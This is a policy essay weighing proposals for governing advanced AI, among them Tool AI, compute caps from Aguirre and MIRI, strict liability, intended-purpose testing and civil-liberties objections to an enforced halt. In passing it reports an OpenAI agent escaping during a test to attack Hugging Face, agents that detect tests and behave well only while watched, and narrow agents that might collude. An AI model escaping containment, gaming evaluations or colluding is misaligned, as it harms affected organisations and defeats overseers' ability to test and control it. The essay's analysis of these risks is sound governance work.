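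| General chatbot | Usually. It answers, and a person decides what to do. | No. Companies offer it for almost any question. | No, though some might accept a version restricted to one tested use. |
| Coding agent | Doubtful. It acts alone, and the model behind it is general and capable. | Partly. Tests can check the code, but not everything else the agent might do. | Probably not, if it runs on a general model. |
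| Hiring filter | Yes. It is narrow and has little power to act. | Yes, if the employer defines the job and checks the predictions. | Often not. Rejected applicants suffer from its mistakes and had no say in it. |
| Police face recognition | Yes. It suggests a match, and an officer decides what to do. | Yes. It compares one face with a set of photographs. | No. Critics object to the surveillance as well as the errors. |

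The chatbot and the police system can both pass as Tool AI and still be unacceptable to ethics critics, because the two camps want to guard against different dangers. Neither a chatbot that waits for instructions nor a face recognition system is likely to seize power, but the chatbot can misinform tenants about their rights, and face recognition can help get an innocent person jailed.

Aguirre would not have to approve of the police system. He compares a tool to a chainsaw and uncontrolled AI to a pet tiger, so he accepts that a tool can still do a great deal of damage. He also says that machines may be unsuitable for judicial matters and life-and-death decisions, and wants existing law extended to cover these uses. Still, a company that sold face recognition to police could quote the slogan "build tools instead" in its advertising, so ethics critics have good reason to be wary of endorsing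 it.

Whether the coding agent counts as a tool depends on its permissions. It is close to Karnofsky's tool if it suggests changes and waits for a programmer to approve them, but it is plainly an agent if it can install software, use the internet and work through the night. The same model can work either way, and a customer may be able to switch between the two in the settings. A regulator who approved the model as a tool would therefore have to monitor how people used it afterwards.

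### General models and agents in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialised biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, although specialised models had helped to supply the sequences. This use is well-scoped even though the GPT-6 models are not, because a biologist can test a protein just as thoroughly whichever model designed it.

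The result makes it harder to persuade companies to adopt either alternative. A company that can offer one model to biologists, lawyers and programmers has less reason to build a narrow one for each. It also has to stop the wrong customers from using the model's knowledge of biology, whereas a separate protein model could stay in the laboratories that need it. Aguirre supports his case for narrow tools with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, which he says took a hundred-thousandth of the computation behind GPT-4. AlphaFold is good evidence that a narrow system can be excellent with little computation, but not that companies will go on building such systems once a general model can do the job.

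Most of the leading companies' products now work as agents, as Branwen predicted on economic grounds. Karnofsky was wrong to expect that software would mostly stay in tool mode. He seems to have been more accurate about safety, because the worst incidents of 2026 involved systems that could act.

Those incidents also matter for the ethics critics' proposal, because having a specific task did not limit what the agent that attacked Hugging Face in July could do. A well-scoped agent also needs restrictions on which systems it can reach and which actions it can take, and safety researchers have thought about these restrictions more than the critics have.

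Bengio and colleagues describe a kind of agent that might satisfy both camps. It would know about and act in only one narrow field, such as driving a car or running a robot in a drug-discovery laboratory. A separate non-agentic system could check its proposals for harm. They warn that several narrow agents might still collude. Ethics critics would still ask about the drivers who lose their jobs, but they could at least examine such a system one use at a time.

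### What each alternative would give up

Aguirre responds to the fear that a halt would delay cures by arguing that biologists with powerful tools would still make rapid progress, and that a cure is little use if AI has caused a war or the collapse of society in the meantime. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that refining models of GPT-4's size, without building bigger ones, could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth.

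The mathematics of 2026 suggests that a freeze on larger models could have sacrificed more than Webb's remark implies. But a proof is an answer, not an action, so Aguirre could say that an oracle might have produced it. Branwen would doubt that an oracle could find proofs as well as a system that had learned by trial and error. Nobody has yet built a Scientist AI capable enough to settle the question.

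Tool AI would also mean giving up the most powerful open models, which anyone can download and alter. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on releasing them because users can remove the safeguards. He recognises that this would leave more power with the companies, and suggests publicly owned AI, payments to the people whose data trained the models, and a public fund that holds shares in AI companies. Ethics critics would probably like several of these ideas, but they would be less happy with his forecast that Tool AI will still displace a great many workers over several years. He proposes some form of basic income in response.

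If companies sold only well-scoped systems, the public would lose the versatility that makes chatbots popular. Someone can ask the same chatbot about a letter from a landlord, a broken spreadsheet and a recipe. No developer would build and test a separate product for every problem, so people with unusual problems would often have no product to help them.

The critics can answer that untested help may be worse than none, and that general models displace better specialised ones. The translation start-up Lesan AI lost investors because of such competition, though its larger rivals' models have improved enormously since. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues may also be right that variety is beneficial in the long run, but someone who relies on a chatbot today would immediately notice losing it.

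A note to *Engineering the future* offers a possible compromise. In it, Aguirre imagines a developer with a fixed amount of computing power who uses half of it for general training and the other half for a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks and have nearly human general intelligence. A hospital could buy such a system to read scans, test it on scans and block every other use. Halt advocates would ask how easily someone could remove the block and turn the system into an agent. Ethics critics would ask whose scans it was trained on and whether those patients had agreed.

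## Compute caps, liability and intended-purpose rules

A company with a profitable general model will not restrict itself to either kind of tool unless the law requires it. Governments could limit the computing power that goes into a model, make companies pay for the harm it does, or forbid them to sell it until they have tested it for a stated use. Halt advocates have written detailed proposals for compute caps and strict liability. The stated-use rule follows from Gebru and Torres's argument about testing, and a version of that rule already governs medical devices.

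### Aguirre's caps on training and running

Aguirre starts with computing power because governments can measure it. Anyone can copy software, but large-scale AI needs specialised chips that few companies can make. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he notes that only ASML makes the machines that etch these chips and TSMC manufactures the vast majority of them. A cap on computing power also avoids disputes over how to define AGI.

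Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind any output of an AI system at 10^27 operations, and the system's speed at 10^20 operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, 100,000 of them would reach the speed limit and take about four months to perform 10^27 operations. Aguirre believed in March 2025 that nobody had yet used that much computation to train a model. He meant the caps to prevent superintelligence, and thinks they are too blunt to prevent AGI unless governments set them very low.

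An appendix, *Compute accounting technical details*, explains which computation to count. The total includes every computation that could have changed the output, from preparing the data to fine-tuning the model. If a company trains a small model on a large one's answers (distillation), the small model's total includes the computation used to train the large one. The count stops where a person has significantly changed the material, and it excludes discarded trial models.

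These rules will be hard to apply to a company whose AI does much of the research. If an agent compares a thousand trial models and keeps one, no human judgement was involved, so the training compute for all thousand presumably counts. Read literally, the rules would also add a chatbot's training compute to the total for every later model trained on a web page the chatbot wrote.

The chips themselves would help to enforce the caps. Many phones already contain hardware that runs only approved software and locks itself if someone steals the phone. AI chips could likewise each hold a secret key for signing messages, and a "governor" with authority over them could then:

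- find a chip by timing its replies (nothing outruns light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away)
- restrict which other chips it connects to, which limits the size of a cluster
- license a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip stops until the governor renews the licence
- certify which code, data and amount of computation produced a model

By default, the governor would be the company that sells the chips. Nvidia could then switch off its customers' models, which is a lot of power for one company. But Aguirre also describes a version in which several governors have to agree.

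He would introduce the system in stages:

1. The US government asks companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10^27 operations.
2. Within about a year, developers register every run above 10^25. Chips in any cluster capable of 10^18 operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s, need regular permission from a governor.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
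4. Chips report directly to the agency, which agrees legal limits with the member countries. It can lower a cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers can prove that larger systems are safe.

Lowering a cap would be politically harder than setting one. Aguirre's limits apply to running a model as well as training it, so a lower cap could outlaw a product that millions of people already use.

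### MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty with far lower limits.

| | Aguirre | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| No new training above | 10^27 operations | 10^24 operations |
| No further training of existing models above | Same cap, counting all earlier training | 10^23 operations |
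| Developers must notify or get approval above | 10^25 (registration) | 10^22 (approval) |
| Smallest cluster under supervision | About 1,000 H100s | More than 16 H100s |
| Who can change the limits | An international agency and its members | A technical director for 30 days, then the US and China |

The draft's ceiling is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had already exceeded it, using about 3 × 10^24 operations in training. By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling by mid-2025. Under the draft, people could keep using these models, because nobody can recall a model that is already on thousands of computers, but they could not train them much further.

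A developer training a model between the two thresholds would have to hand over its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It could use only methods on an approved list. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would move every cluster of more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared buildings open to inspection. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

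The limit of 16 is based on how long illegal training would take. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic rate need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone could therefore hide a small cluster but would need a long time to train a forbidden model on it. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

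The draft would also prohibit research on better general training methods and more efficient AI chips, while allowing research on applications such as medical diagnosis. The technical body could let a medical or self-driving system exceed the training ceiling. This exception is the part of the draft closest to what ethics critics want, although officials would have to judge that the system is safe without having to consider whether it benefits the people it is used on.

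### What better algorithms do to a cap

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research because a fixed cap becomes looser every year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, *C*, and related it to the number of training operations, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much extra computation helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, each with several sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given result fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

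The table shows what happens to a result that needs 10^27 operations now. The threefold rate is an older estimate that MIRI uses, and Ho and colleagues get the twentyfold rate from the Llama 3.1 models alone.

| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^24 |
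| 20 times | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

At the middle rate, a sixfold gain each year, a developer who obeyed a fixed cap of 10^27 operations could in two years build what would take 3.6 × 10^28 today. To hold capability still, the agency would have to cut the cap by about 14 percent every month. Legislatures are much slower. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force, long enough for the gain to exceed 500-fold. Even MIRI's ceiling would fail without the research ban MIRI proposes alongside it, because a result that needs 10^27 operations today would need fewer than 10^24 in just under four years.

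Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computing power a given sum buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Together with a sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $1.6 million in two years. Inspectors would also have to look for ever smaller clusters. If 16 H100s are the most a government can safely leave unsupervised now, the equivalent in two years is less than half of one chip.

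The sixfold figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues' full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold, and they assume that algorithms improve equally for small and large training runs. Tom Davidson explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. If so, the last rows of the calculation are too pessimistic, because a method that saves a lot at 10^27 operations may save little at 10^24. But even a threefold gain would make a fixed cap obsolete within a few years. Aguirre cited a gain of 2.5 times a year in image recognition and conceded that a cap would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as quickly.

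By December 2026 there was evidence that Aguirre's cap was already too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Aguirre's cap would have allowed each of them at least ten times as many operations. They would also have fallen below the 10^26 reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded. MIRI's ceiling would have prohibited almost any model of this kind.

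Kaplan's statement does not rule out larger models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that the next one would need about 1.5 × 10^27. If that is right, the first Anthropic model blocked by Aguirre's cap would come in 2027. Nesov also suspected that Anthropic had distilled one of its smaller models from Mythos. If so, that model's total would be larger under Aguirre's accounting than in Anthropic's own figure.

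### Limits on something other than training runs

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute cap, a limit based on loss accounts for better algorithms, because they lower the loss.

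But much of what companies now do to improve models is not reflected in loss. Kaplan points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from the results of its attempts. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone might therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create new safety risks. Anthropic would instead test what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the company's research is done by AI, and would also have outside evaluators inside the laboratories.

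A cap on each training run also does not cover the thousands of smaller experiments that produce better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for limiting the computing power companies use for research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose to do this by having companies log every job their chips run. In their example, the share of computing power a company uses to make models more capable falls from 66 to 20 percent, and more goes to serving customers.

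Tadepalli models the pace of progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. If labour stayed the same, cutting research's share of computing power from 66 to 20 percent would reduce the pace to about 58 percent of its previous level. But labour would not stay the same if AI agents were doing more and more of the work.

AI systems that do AI research are also a problem for MIRI's treaty, which lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors would find it much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought existing AI was too weak for this to matter much. By November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli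 thinks the true share is below half, but even that would make the treaty's permission to run existing models a serious gap.

Halt advocates are the main defenders of caps, though they disagree about how low to set them. Chipmakers and national regulators would enforce a cap day to day, but both Aguirre and MIRI think a lasting one requires the United States and China to agree. The ethics critics have less reason to defend a cap. It might reduce the demand for data centres, which Bender and Gebru would like, but a program that wrongly rejects job applicants may use too little computation for any cap to affect it. Aguirre also expects objections about privacy and surveillance.

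### Strict liability and its safe harbours

Ordinary negligence law makes a company pay for harm if somebody proves it was careless. Carelessness is difficult to prove with AI, because several companies may have contributed to a system whose behaviour none of them can explain. Under strict liability, the victim has to prove only that the system caused the harm. Courts already apply strict liability to explosives and wild animals.

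Aguirre would apply it to advanced systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. He adds "joint and several" liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any responsible company and leave the companies to divide the bill. If such a system wiped a hospital's records, the hospital could sue the developer or the company that hosted the system, without showing which of them made the mistake. Ordinary users would not be liable. Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, because Aguirre thinks very large companies can absorb fines. A judge could also order a company to stop dangerous work before anyone was hurt.

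A company could return to ordinary fault-based law through any of several safe harbours:

- *Small.* The model's training and running stay below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.
- *Weak.* It performs below the level of a human expert at its intended tasks.
- *Narrow.* Its developer designed and trained it for a fixed, quite limited set of tasks.
- *Passive.* It can do little without direct human involvement, even after modest changes.
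- *Guaranteed.* Its developer can prove that it is safe, or show that the expected harm is negligible.

A company that relies on the model's size would need only credible estimates of the model's computation. To rely on the other grounds, it would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument with evidence, to an agency or an approved auditor.

The exemption for small models would now defeat much of the scheme. A threshold ten times lower than the training cap would be 10^26 FLOP, and most Claude models of 2026 fell below that. If a legislature had set the threshold there, Anthropic could have claimed the safe harbour for many of its best models just by reporting their size, provided they also ran below the speed threshold and distillation did not push up their totals. A legislature could lower the threshold every year or, more simply, drop the exemption and make companies show that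 a model is weak, narrow, passive or safe.

Strict liability might have changed OpenAI's behaviour before its agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because the regime covers systems under test as well as products. Unless OpenAI had qualified for a safe harbour, Hugging Face could have recovered its losses without proving carelessness. But the damages for one intrusion are likely to be small compared with the cost of developing a leading model, so liability would probably have led OpenAI to improve containment rather than halt development.

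Liability also deters least where the danger is greatest. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent the damage beyond what it can pay. After an extinction there would be no court and nobody to sue. Personal liability and injunctions only partly solve this problem, and Aguirre himself wants regulation as well. For Yudkowsky and Soares, liability could be at most a minor supplement to a treaty.

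Ethics critics want companies to pay for the harm they do, but this regime would exempt many of the products the critics complain about. A hiring filter is narrow, and police face recognition is both narrow and passive. A companion chatbot that talks to a teenager is also passive if it can only reply. Megan Garcia, who appeared in FLI's campaign after her son's suicide, might gain nothing from the strict regime and have to rely on existing law. A legislature could correct this by making developers strictly liable for certain injuries as well as for certain kinds of AI.

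### How intended-purpose law works

The European Union's rules for medical devices require a manufacturer to state what a product is for, and that statement determines the manufacturer's duties. An app that counts heartbeats may be an ordinary fitness product if the company sells it to joggers, but it becomes a medical device if the company says it detects heart disease. The company must then produce evidence that the app does so safely. Regulators look at advertising as well as the label, so a manufacturer cannot avoid these duties by printing "for entertainment only" on the box while promising diagnoses on its website.

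The EU's AI Act uses the same idea. It treats software as high-risk if its intended purpose is, for example, to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. The provider has to assess the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures suited to its purpose. A customer who gives a general system a new high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

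Intended-purpose rules fit general models badly because, as Gebru and Torres argue, nobody can state such a model's purpose precisely enough to test it. If the developer leaves its customers to define the purpose, each customer has to answer for a model whose training data it has never seen. After a long fight, European lawmakers gave general-purpose models separate rules in the EU's AI Act, with the strictest duties presumed to apply above 10^25 training operations. The Act therefore relies on computing power where intended purpose fails, and that threshold will become less effective as algorithms improve. Aguirre complains that the Act can restrict AGI's deployment in Europe but does nothing to prevent its development.

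### No deployment without a tested purpose

Gebru and Torres's argument supports a stricter rule, under which no company could deploy a system without a stated and tested purpose. A pharmacy chain that wanted a program to answer customers' questions might have to do the following:

1. *State the purpose.* The program answers adults' questions in English about medicines that need no prescription, and refers everything else to a pharmacist.
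2. *Set the standard before testing.* It may give dangerous advice no more than once in 1,000 answers.
3. *Test it.* If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, a run of 3,000 answers without a dangerous one would happen only about 5 percent of the time. A clean run that long is therefore reasonable evidence that the program meets the standard, provided that the test questions resemble what customers ask.
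4. *Get approval.* An independent assessor checks the tests, and a regulator allows the sale or refuses it.
5. *Restrict it.* The developer blocks other uses and limits which computer systems the program can reach.
6. *Keep watching.* The pharmacy reports failures, and the developer tests again whenever it changes the model.

The third step shows why nobody could approve a general agent in this way. To show that an agent causes a disaster less than once in a million tasks, a company would need to run about three million trials without a disaster, and the trials would have to resemble tasks that users have not yet invented. An agent that detected the tests could also behave well only while they lasted.

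The rule would have kept today's general chatbots off the market in their present form, along with coding agents that can browse the internet freely, but it might not have stopped the race to AGI. Regulators would have had to decide whether OpenAI could sell access to a general model as long as each customer built an approved product on it. If they allowed this, the company could have kept training larger models and earned its money from thousands of pharmacies, banks and schools. A ban on such sales would have eliminated the largest market for general models, leaving investors with much less reason to fund one.

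Even then, a company could train a superintelligence and use it only for its own research. Legislators could close part of this gap by counting internal use as deployment. But the agent that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, so a rule that requires more testing would also need to require strict containment. Companies might also seek approval for ten thousand narrow purposes and end up with something close to a general product. Ethics critics might not mind much if the companies had really tested the product for each purpose, but Yudkowsky and Soares would say the danger lies in the underlying model.

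Sector regulators could do most of the enforcement, since a medicines agency, for example, already knows how to judge medical claims. But they would need many more staff and could do little about models that people download and adapt at home. Critics who object to a purpose itself, such as predicting crime, would still need a ban on that purpose.

### Could a legislature combine them?

The three methods are compatible, and each covers something the others miss. Aguirre already combines caps and liability with licences. Under his plan, a developer whose system was strong in two of his three properties would register before training it and pass independent audits before release. A system strong in all three would need approval before training began and an off switch that nobody could remove.

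These licences would restrict today's companies much more than his caps do. In 2025 he counted GPT-4 as strong only in generality. An agent that can finish a day's expert programming by itself would probably count as strong in all three, even if it used a tenth of the permitted computation. But, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A sensible law would use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must apply for a licence, and tests during and after training to decide what they may do next.

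Liability could then connect this to the ethics critics' rule. A company might face ordinary liability when its product caused harm while doing what regulators had approved, and strict liability when the harm came from a use the company had not stated and tested. General models would be legal but expensive to sell, which would give developers a reason to restrict what their products do.

The camps would probably disagree about lighter liability for approved uses. Aguirre suggests that compliance with regulation could become a safe harbour. Companies would have a strong incentive to seek approval, but a tenant harmed by an approved screening program would have to prove fault. Ethics critics would have good reason to insist on strict liability for approved uses too, at least for decisions about housing, work and policing.

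A country could adopt the licences, the liability and the rule about stated purposes on its own, because it controls its own market and courts. These measures would not stop a determined company from moving its research abroad, or a government from building a superintelligence in secret. Only limits on chips and research could do that, and those limits get harder to enforce as algorithms improve.

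## Civil-liberties and Global South objections to an enforced halt

Enforcing limits on chips and research would require inspectors and intelligence agencies, and perhaps armed force. Many people who distrust AI companies distrust these institutions just as much. Civil-liberties groups fear that governments would abuse the power to stop AI development, and leaders of small countries complain that large ones write the rules without them. These objections are mostly about the powers a halt would require and who would hold them, so designing the halt differently might address some of the objections.

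### What enforcement would take

MIRI's draft treaty is the most demanding plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes how governments would enforce it:

- *Finding chips.* Police and intelligence agencies would trace chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Inspectors would then have continuing physical access to them. MIRI rejects voluntary registration because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips.
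- *Watching researchers.* MIRI thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research. Governments would interview them, gather intelligence on what they were doing and encourage colleagues to report violations.
- *Limiting publication.* MIRI cites existing American restrictions on publishing nuclear research as a precedent.
- *Putting pressure on countries that refuse.* Members would deny them chips and chipmaking equipment, then impose sanctions. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could turn to "other means at their disposal", which presumably include sabotage and military strikes.

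Aguirre's caps would need fewer of these powers, at least at first. In *How to not build AGI*, he says the rules would apply only to fairly large clusters and place requirements on only a few major companies.

### Surveillance of chips and researchers

Opponents of chip tracking often bring up the Clipper chip, which the US government wanted manufacturers to put into phones in the 1990s. It had a backdoor that would let police read encrypted messages. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it, and only one commercial phone ever contained it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. The centre was objecting to an American bill against chip smuggling, which involves much the same hardware as an enforced halt would. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill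 would make location checks mandatory within 180 days and could later add features that throttle a chip.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, has criticized how the US government already uses its power over AI companies. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, and objected in particular to the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic. They were not discussing a halt, but an agency that could lock companies' chips would have an even better way to punish those it disliked.

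Supporters of tracking reply that it can be designed to reveal very little. Aguirre would limit oversight to telemetry, with no direct access to data or models, and publish the software so that anyone could check what it records. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that chip operators already monitor each processor's power use and temperature, whereas the smuggling bill would only check that a chip was still within a 50-mile radius. Such a check seems technically feasible. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes how a few engineers built a confidential location check for Nvidia's H100 in several weeks, using ready-made software.

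This is a good answer for location, since knowing which city a chip is in tells a government almost nothing about anyone's private life. But to enforce a halt, inspectors also have to know what the chip is computing. Aguirre believes current chips already have the hardware for a first version of his scheme. MIRI considers remote checks immature and wants inspectors on site, where the same machines may be processing medical records and private messages.

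Aguirre concedes that the rules would also have to cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips and algorithms improved. MIRI says that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would not be morally desirable even if it worked. It proposes stopping the research that makes training cheaper, which would mean monitoring several thousand researchers so that governments need not monitor everyone's computers.

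There is no equivalent of a confidential location check for those researchers, because an inspector can't find out whether they are working on forbidden ideas without asking about their ideas. American law might not allow this either. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, found that the US Constitution places significant constraints on licensing models and classifying AI research, and that the First Amendment may protect some algorithms and outputs. Scher also helped write MIRI's treaty, so halt advocates know about the problem. Privacy-preserving technology may make a compute cap tolerable, but it does little to make a research ban tolerable, and the cap would soon stop working without the ban.

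MIRI admits that a government could abuse the system, and suggests multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. It argues that the alternative is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence would give perhaps one to ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument is persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon. A sceptic would see a guaranteed loss of liberty in exchange for protection against something that may never happen.

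### Resilience and the nuclear comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the most developed case against restricting who can build powerful AI. They call such restrictions nonproliferation, and they want governments to invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they describe three features that make a policy "extraordinary" and therefore harder to justify:

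1. It restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a developer whose model a criminal might misuse.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency order.

MIRI's treaty clearly has the first feature, and also the second when the worry is misuse. It need not have the third, because legislatures could debate and ratify it.

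Kapoor and Narayanan then compare AI with nuclear weapons, which took an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation to control. Those efforts worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The two writers see no such bottleneck in AI, where the main techniques are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. Governments that tried to maintain control would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, from export rules to licences for models and limits on what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask anyone who favours the first restrictions to say where they would stop.

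Aguirre thinks that advanced chips are the bottleneck, and that they are easier to control than uranium because built-in hardware can restrict their use. He is right about the largest training runs today. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) similarly argues that building the bomb, a centralised and enormously expensive national project, resembles training with huge amounts of computing power but not the later spread of cheap, capable models. It quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said that nobody can control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in five years. If better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, as MIRI estimates, training a given model would take 243 times less computation after five years. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb has never fallen like that, so the nuclear comparison is a much stronger argument for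 acting soon than for relying on chip controls for decades.

Both sides expect rivals to catch up quickly but draw opposite conclusions. MIRI estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and so wants a worldwide halt. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should use those months to protect hospitals and power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and pay people to find security flaws. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI, and would not require anyone to get permission to train a model.

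MIRI replies that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, take far fewer resources to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually win, they might not patch every system before the first attacks. More fundamentally, DNA screening and better patches are designed mainly to stop people who misuse AI, and neither would reliably stop a superintelligence that could invent weapons nobody had thought of.

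Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that nonproliferation is appealing, and possibly even necessary, if future AI will be a superintelligence. They also admit that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They reject that premise because they expect AI to spread slowly and remain under human control like earlier technologies. In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) said that they had been too confident in companies' precautions and had underestimated progress in hacking, but they kept their general framework.

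Resilience isn't a substitute for a halt if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence. Halt advocates still have good reason to support resilience, since it would help if a treaty failed or somebody cheated.

### Protection for the leading companies

Narayanan and Kapoor also fear that restrictions would concentrate the industry and create two problems that open models avoid. If only a few companies may build powerful models, thousands of products will depend on those models and share their flaws, much as many computers in the 2000s shared the Microsoft Windows flaws that let worms spread. Outside researchers would also lose the deep access they need to study safety.

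Halt advocates can answer the charge that a halt would give the leading companies permission to continue, because it would stop them too. OpenAI could not buy an exemption from MIRI's ceiling, and no company would get a licence to build superintelligence.

A halt doesn't entirely protect competition, however. MIRI's treaty lets companies keep running their existing models, so whoever had the best one when the freeze began could keep selling it while the law prevented newcomers from training a better one, and this might last for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan's own evidence makes this less alarming, because they say open models are at most a few months behind the leaders, and a freeze would keep them about that close. A legislature could also regulate prices or require companies to share the frozen models with competitors and outside researchers.

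The concentration objection applies more strongly to a licensing system that lets development continue than to a halt. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and long safety cases, but a small laboratory may not be able to. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that "we must pace the frontier". In *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, Hendrix (2026) asks who would decide. If the pace allows Anthropic to continue but keeps others from catching up, the company benefits from the rule whatever Amodei's motives.

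### Military control

Enforcement could also involve armies and intelligence agencies in AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI executive Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from pursuing destabilising AI projects by threatening sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. States would also keep dangerous AI away from rogue groups and use AI to strengthen their own economies and armed forces. These recommendations are close to what opponents of militarisation fear. The paper doesn't propose a halt, but it shows that a government can take catastrophic risk seriously and respond by building more military AI.

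Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that states have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies, from tanks and missiles to surveillance and supercomputers, and kept them for their own use. EFF's Matthew Guariglia told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans' Rights from Government AI*). Gebru would ban police use of face recognition even if it worked perfectly, and people who share that view are unlikely to welcome new authority for an intelligence agency to inspect data centres.

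Halt advocates' best reply is that a real halt would bind armies too. MIRI worries about secret state projects and wants American and Chinese inspectors to look for them. Defence ministries would lose one of the main advantages they might seek from AI, the ability to train a larger model than anyone else. This answers the objection only if the treaty contains no military exemption, and governments usually ask for one. For both camps, a ban on civilian development that exempted armies would be worse than no ban.

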